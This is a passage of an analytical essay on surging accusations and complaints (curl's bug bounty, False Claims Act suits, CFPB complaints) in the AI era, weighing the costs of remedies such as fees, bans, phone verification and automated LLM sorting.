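LWN, a news site for Linux developers, recounts the remedies Stenberg tried before he gave up on the bounty. He added a question to the form asking whether the reporter had used AI. Three or four people admitted it, and then nobody did. He banned people who sent slop, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked a little. The blog post *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes the project's warning that it would "ban you and ridicule you in public" for wasting the team's time.

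The bounty ended at the end of January 2026. In the announcement, which LWN's *Stenberg* quotes, he wrote that the endless slop took "a serious mental toll" and was sometimes slow to debunk. He also complained that reporters argued at length for their findings but rarely helped to improve the software. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* repeats the project's explanation that money gave people too strong an incentive to "make up" problems in bad faith. The project still accepts reports but no longer pays honest researchers for them.

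Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, and the project did not conclude that such reports were worthless. According to etn.se's *cURL removes bug bounties*, Joshua Rogers, who is known for finding bugs with AI, thought ending the payments was a great idea. In May 2026 Stenberg reported on five findings about curl from what was then Anthropic's newest model. The security team confirmed one as a vulnerability, dismissed three as false alarms and judged the last an ordinary bug. One in five is better than one in twenty, but five findings are too few to establish a rate, and they came from a much stronger model than most people had been using in 2025. A maintainer who discarded every report that looked machine-written would have missed that vulnerability and the hundred or more earlier corrections.

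### Whistleblower suits from people outside the company

The American False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company on the government's behalf for defrauding the government. Lawyers call this a *qui tam* suit. The complaint stays secret while the Department of Justice investigates and decides whether to take over the case. If the suit succeeds, the whistleblower usually receives between 15% and 30% of the money recovered.

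Whistleblowers filed 1,297 of these suits in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. The previous record, set a year earlier, was 980. They filed over 780 more in the first seven months of the next fiscal year, through 30 April 2026. At that pace, the full-year total would be about 1,340.

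The Department of Justice's *FOCUS Initiative for Data Miners Filing Qui Tam Complaints* (2026) attributes much of the increase to "data miners", companies or individuals who search public government data for signs of fraud and have no inside knowledge of the firm they accuse. They have filed more than 45% of the suits since fiscal year 2024. The department expects many of them to use advanced AI, but it doesn't say how many do, and people can search a spreadsheet of government loans without AI.

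Most of the evidence that AI contributed to the increase comes from lawyers. Bantz (2026) interviewed several for *With Data And AI, Whistleblowers Set Off An FCA Tidal Wave*, an article for the legal news service Law360. Scott Marrah of Reed Smith said that complaints that would once have been a paragraph long now run to 10 or 20 pages with citations, and are clearly AI-assisted. Joe Whitley of Womble Bond Dickinson said the longer documents take more time to rebut. Gejaa Gobena, a former federal fraud prosecutor now at Hogan Lovells, thought the government was "getting overwhelmed".

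Nearly all of these lawyers defend companies against such suits. They see the complaints firsthand, but their clients benefit if judges and officials regard data miners as a nuisance. The lawyers also gain from the rise in complaints. Agustin Orozco of Crowell & Moring said that False Claims Act work had grown from half of his practice to perhaps 80%.

In their best example of harm to an innocent company, the government itself, not a whistleblower, misread data in which one of Marrah's clients looked unusual, and sent the company a subpoena. The investigation seems to have ended after officials listened to the company's explanation, but by then the company had already had to respond. A private data miner may be less willing to stop. If the department declines a case, the whistleblower can pursue it alone, and Douglas Baruch of Morgan Lewis warned that defending such a suit could be too expensive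 for some companies.

It is still unknown how many of the new suits have merit. The government has pursued about 22% of all *qui tam* suits in recent years, but the department does not publish a separate figure for data miners. In pandemic loan fraud, the department has reached about 840 settlements and judgments. More than three quarters of them came from cases it started itself, and it takes this as a sign that whistleblowers' suits in this area succeed less often. That conclusion can't be drawn without knowing how many suits each side brought. If whistleblowers filed only a fifth of the loan cases but accounted for just under a quarter of the settlements and judgments, their suits succeeded more often than the department's.

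Future changes in the 22% figure will also be hard to interpret. If the department pursued 22% of the 980 suits filed in 2024, it took on about 216. With staff for only that many, it would pursue 17% of the 1,297 suits filed in 2025, even if the new suits were as strong as the old ones. An insider with a strong case would then be less likely to get government help because other people had filed more suits.

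The department responded in April 2026 by announcing FOCUS, an initiative that lets data miners meet its fraud lawyers and explain why their signals point to fraud rather than something innocent. The meeting is optional, but the department will give priority to data miners who show analytical rigour and know the rules of the programme they are examining. Lucas Issacharoff (2026), whose firm, Lieff Cabraser, represents whistleblowers, called the initiative both an opportunity and a warning, and advised data miners to choose their lawyers carefully. *DOJ's New FOCUS Initiative Addresses Rising Number of FCA Qui Tam Cases*, a law-firm commentary on LexBlog, suggests that FOCUS may create new ways to get suits dismissed early.

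This is discounting by source, which harms honest accusers less than other kinds of discounting do. The new guidance is not aimed at insiders with documents. It is most likely to hurt an amateur who has found a real fraud in public data but has no lawyer, no track record and no idea how to get a meeting.

### Six million complaints, mostly about credit reports

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) takes complaints about banks, lenders and debt collectors, and about the agencies that keep records of how people repay their debts. It forwards most complaints to the company concerned, which has to answer. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) gives these totals:

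| Year | Complaints received |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 352,400 |
| 2021 | 994,000 |
| 2023 | 1,657,600 |
| 2024 | 3,187,900 |
| 2025 | 6,635,400 |

Complaints nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so something else started the rise. The Bureau blames firms that charge people to "repair" their credit records, as well as social media influencers who urge followers to complain. It adds that language models and AI agents "further complicate" matters. According to WTOP's *Should you even bother making a complaint to the CFPB* (2026), some people think more Americans have simply heard of the agency, and others think tight budgets make people unwilling to overlook a wrongful charge. Complaints about credit records made up 88% of the 2025 total, but complaints about current accounts were also 69% above their average for the previous two years, which credit repair does not obviously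 explain.

One study helps to set an upper limit on how much of the increase AI caused, at least up to 2024. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) examined 687,241 complaints to the Bureau from January 2022 to August 2024, and estimated that by the end of that period language models had helped to write roughly 18% of the text. If the same share of all 2024 complaints had been written with AI's help, that would be about 574,000. Even if none of those would have been filed without AI, they would account for little more than a third of that year's increase. The estimate covers only complaints with a published narrative and stops before the biggest rise, so AI may have contributed far more in 2025.

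The Bureau kept up with the volume, sending 97% of the complaints it forwarded in 2025 to a company within a day. At that stage it mainly passes complaints on, so the accused companies did most of the work. Consumers made about 5.1 million complaints about the three largest credit reporting agencies, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, or roughly 4,700 a day for each. Companies of all kinds still answered 99.6% of their complaints on time. Large firms with standard procedures can evidently answer accusations in numbers that would overwhelm a building contractor. An answer sent on time isn't necessarily careful, though, and many consumers complained that the agencies had taken a lender's word without investigating properly.

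The number of valid complaints is harder to determine. The Bureau found only 7% "not actionable", but that category covers complaints it couldn't process, so false ones may have passed. Companies returned about 470,000 complaints, roughly 8% of those they received, because they suspected fraud. One of the three large agencies made more than 90% of these returns. A consumer can complain about up to four companies in one sitting, so fraudsters would probably target all three agencies. Either they preferred one agency, or that agency was much more willing than the others to call a complaint fraudulent.

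The relief figures suggest the opposite but are no more reliable. Companies reported correcting something or giving other non-monetary relief in 40% of credit reporting cases, about 2.1 million. A company might delete a disputed entry because it was wrong or because deleting it was quicker than arguing. Goodwin's *The Bureau Moves to Clean Up a Complaint System* (2026) explains that the Bureau has since learned that companies were applying the non-monetary relief category inconsistently.

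In February 2026 the Bureau began warning people not to file a complaint about a credit record until they had disputed the error with the reporting agency. In June it announced that people opening new accounts must verify both an email address and a mobile phone number, and that third parties must disclose their relationship to the consumer. The Bureau also plans to check postal addresses and may let agencies return a complaint unanswered if the consumer skipped the dispute. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Announces Major Overhaul of Consumer Complaint System* (2026) counts the overhaul among the most significant revisions since the Bureau began taking complaints in 2011.

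The rule about disputing first may not remove many junk complaints. In 88% of credit reporting complaints, the consumer said they had already tried to settle the matter with the company, though the rate in companies' own records is different and some of these consumers may be mistaken or lying. Anyone willing to invent an identity theft will also be willing to claim falsely that they disputed it with the company first.

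The notices could put off people with real errors to report. The National Consumer Law Center's *Despite new hurdles, consumers should continue to submit complaints* (2026) objects that the law that created the Bureau does not require consumers to go to the agencies first. It also points out that the warnings appear before all complaints, including those about mortgages. A campaigner at another consumer group called the warnings intimidating. Consumer groups have an interest in a complaint system that is easy to use, and the companies have an interest in fewer complaints. Cooley's *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal* notes that the February notice largely followed wording that one industry group had proposed.

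Goodwin's lawyers also relay the Bureau's warning that large numbers of questionable complaints delay legitimate ones. This seems inconsistent with a system that forwarded nearly every complaint within a day, though the delay might occur later, inside the companies. Future figures may not show whether legitimate complaints are delayed, because the Bureau will now count a complaint as backlogged only after 30 days.

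### Did companies start to disbelieve AI-written complaints?

Complaints written with AI did better than others, the opposite of what we would expect if easier writing had made the companies sceptical. Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, analysed 1,134,512 complaints to the Bureau from 2015 to 2024. Use of language models rose sharply after the release of ChatGPT, and they estimate that using one raised a consumer's chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points, give or take about two points.

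People who use AI may differ from people who don't, so a simple comparison of their success rates could mislead. Shin and colleagues therefore used an instrumental variable, an outside factor that makes people more or less likely to use a language model but should not otherwise affect whether they win. If the success rate also changes with this factor, the language model is probably the reason. The method depends on the assumption that the factor doesn't affect success in any other way, which nobody can test completely. Shin and colleagues also found that the people who adopted AI were more likely than others to lose without it.

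An earlier, simpler comparison by two of the researchers showed a wider gap. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) reports that 56% of the complaints that looked AI-written won compensation, compared with 37% of the rest. Their study also included an experiment in which ChatGPT rewrote real complaints. Participants rated the writers' likelihood of receiving compensation at 3.5 on a seven-point scale for the rewritten complaints and 2.8 for the originals. The rewriting appears to have helped by making the complaints clearer and more polite.

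Polished job proposals on Freelancer.com, by contrast, lost value. Two differences probably matter. An employer there chose one applicant from dozens, while a bank answers each complaint separately, so one polished complaint doesn't necessarily hurt another's chances. A bank can also check the customer's account, so a complaint that helps staff find the wrongful charge is useful whoever wrote it.

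This result is limited evidence against discounting. The complaints studied end in 2024, before the volume doubled again and before the Bureau complained publicly about AI agents. The companies also may not have known which complaints were AI-written, in which case they could not have discounted them for that reason. Relief does not prove that a complaint was true, and better writing may have won money for some people who did not deserve it as well as for people who did.

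The finding is good news, though, for honest accusers who write badly. *AI in complaints*, Ombudsman Western Australia's guide for public agencies, likewise argues that AI can help vulnerable people put a complaint into words, which also helps the agency see what went wrong. The ombudsman's rule is that AI use "does not matter" if the reader can understand the problem.

The guide also lists problems with AI-written complaints. Some cite irrelevant laws or get the facts wrong, and a few still contain a placeholder such as "[insert information]". Complainants also use AI to rewrite complaints after the agency has rejected them, which puts a public servant in the same loop as Calcado. The guide suggests mild remedies. An agency can phone the person, ask them to explain the problem in their own words, or publish a short prompt that makes a chatbot write a simple, clear complaint.

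The drawback is staff time. A five-minute call about each of the Bureau's 6.6 million complaints would take about 553,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for about 276 people.

### Rises with other causes

A sharp rise in complaints during the AI years may have little to do with AI. NOTUS's *Inspectors General Are Seeing More Whistleblower Retaliation Cases Under Trump* reports that the US Department of Energy's inspector general, who investigates misconduct in the department, opened 45 investigations into alleged retaliation against whistleblowers in fiscal year 2025, up from five the year before. It also reports that staff at the Environmental Protection Agency referred 58 hotline calls about retaliation for review, up from nine.

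Those increases are far steeper than the rise in False Claims Act suits, and nobody in the article mentions AI. The obvious explanation is that the new administration has dismissed large numbers of federal workers and encouraged them to report on one another. Mark Greenblatt, a former inspector general whom President Trump fired, suggested that possibility and two others, that people might be deliberately overwhelming the offices with complaints or that the complaints might be coming from outside the agencies. The Energy Department's figure counts investigations the office chose to open, so it is unlikely to consist mostly of junk.

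The same offices would have fallen behind even if complaints had not risen. The Energy Department's inspector general lost about 30% of its staff. If the team handling retaliation shrank by the same proportion, a ninefold increase in cases meant nearly thirteen times as many per investigator. AI caused neither the rise in complaints nor the resulting delay, although complaints rose while chatbots spread.

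Automated systems can also produce a flood of poor reports when nobody is trying to smear anyone. In 2026, for example, American officers who investigate the sexual abuse of children online testified that many of the reports they get from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, are "junk". American law penalises a platform for failing to report apparent abuse material that it knows about, while a needless report has almost no downside for the platform, so a company in doubt has good reason to send one. Officers then have to open it, because until they do, a useless report can look the same as one about a child in danger.

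### What each remedy costs, and whom it keeps out

Suppose a building regulator charges $20 to file a complaint. The accuser who paid $100 for 1,000 accusations against the contractor would have to pay another $20,000, which would stop most people. But a rival builder who hopes to take over a $50,000 job can easily afford to file five or ten. The labourer who saw envelopes change hands gains nothing personally from an inspection, and he may decide to keep his $20. The regulator could refund the fee when a complaint proves justified, but the labourer would still lose his money if his complaint was true and the inspectors couldn't prove it.

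A filing fee also does little to deter suits when the potential reward is large. Filing a lawsuit in an American federal court costs a few hundred dollars, while a whistleblower's share of a $1 million recovery is usually at least $150,000. Whistleblower suits rose by a third in one year with that fee in place.

The curl project ended its bug bounty to deter people who had been inventing flaws for money, and doing so cost it nothing. Removing a reward deters only accusers who want to be paid, not those with a grudge. In whistleblower cases it would also do serious damage, because employees who report an employer's fraud may never work in the industry again, and Congress increased the incentives in 1986 to bring them forward. The Justice Department reported more than $5.3 billion in settlements and judgments from whistleblowers' suits in fiscal year 2025. Most of that money must come from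 suits filed years ago, so it is a reason to keep the reward but not evidence about the quality of the new filings.

Stenberg's bans failed because banned users could easily create new identities. Bans work better when the gatekeeper verifies phone numbers. Verification also makes it harder for one agent to pose as fifty witnesses, because that would take fifty numbers. The gatekeeper can keep the verified names private, which protects the bookkeeper better than signing a public post would.

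The phone check excludes people who don't have their own mobile phone, including some who are old or poor, and people who don't trust the agency to keep their information secret. The CFPB's rule on third parties may also discourage relatives or charity workers from filing for someone who can't do it alone. The check might not stop credit repair firms, which the CFPB most wants to stop, because they have real clients with phones and could ask each one to read out the code.

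The threat of public ridicule matters most to people with a reputation in the field. A student who is only 60% sure they have found a flaw in curl has reason to keep quiet, while someone using a throwaway account has nothing to fear. Financial penalties in court have the same problem. An American judge can order a whistleblower to pay the company's legal costs if they pursue a clearly frivolous case without the government and lose. That deters people with assets and may frighten an honest employee who cannot judge how strong the case is.

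The Department of Justice asks data miners to rule out innocent explanations and to state the facts of the alleged fraud in detail, as court rules already require. A demand like this is the best protection for a target. The bookkeeper can meet it with payment records, but the apprentice can't because she has only her testimony.

Evidence rules also favour people who know how to complain. Public Citizen's *Study finds the average successful complaint to the CFPB complaint database* reprints the abstract of research on nearly two million complaints to the CFPB, in which successful consumers received $1,470 on average. Consumers with higher incomes and more education were more likely to ask explicitly for a refund and attach supporting documents. Anyone can learn to do both from a chatbot, so this advantage may shrink, but a chatbot can't replace a missing receipt.

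Much also depends on what counts as evidence. Many people who complain about their credit records attach an identity theft report from the Federal Trade Commission, another American consumer agency. The consumer fills in that report, so it mostly repeats the accusation on an official form. A bank's record of where the disputed card was used would be far better evidence, but the consumer usually doesn't have it.

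**Automated sorting.** Software that reads every complaint is the only one of these measures whose cost barely grows with volume. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, tested how fairly such software might treat complainants. Two language models, instructed to keep the facts the same, rewrote each of 1,000 real complaints to the CFPB in 36 styles that suggested writers of different ages, places, education and social standing. Three AI systems then decided whether each writer should get money, some other remedy or nothing.

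Writers who sounded older, better educated or better off did slightly better, but their rates of winning money differed by no more than half a percentage point. Inconsistency was a larger problem, with two versions of the same complaint getting different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time, depending on the system. Some rewrites had changed a relevant fact, but the inconsistency persisted among rewrites that passed independent checks. An honest complainant could therefore lose because of wording unrelated to the merits.

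Priest also tried rewriting every complaint in one plain style before the decision. For one system, this removed 94% of the gap linked to education and 87% of the gap linked to social standing. It did not make individual decisions more consistent, and for another system it reversed two of the gaps.

All three systems responded at least 49 times as strongly to changes in the relevant facts as to changes in style, which is what a fair sorter should do. To test this, Priest had a language model add a documented bank error and a dollar loss to complaints that had not mentioned them. The systems became more generous, though they had no bank records to check the new facts against. A regulator that sorted complaints on their text alone would treat a liar's invented details the same way, and might send the labourer's short, vague and accurate complaint to the bottom of the pile.
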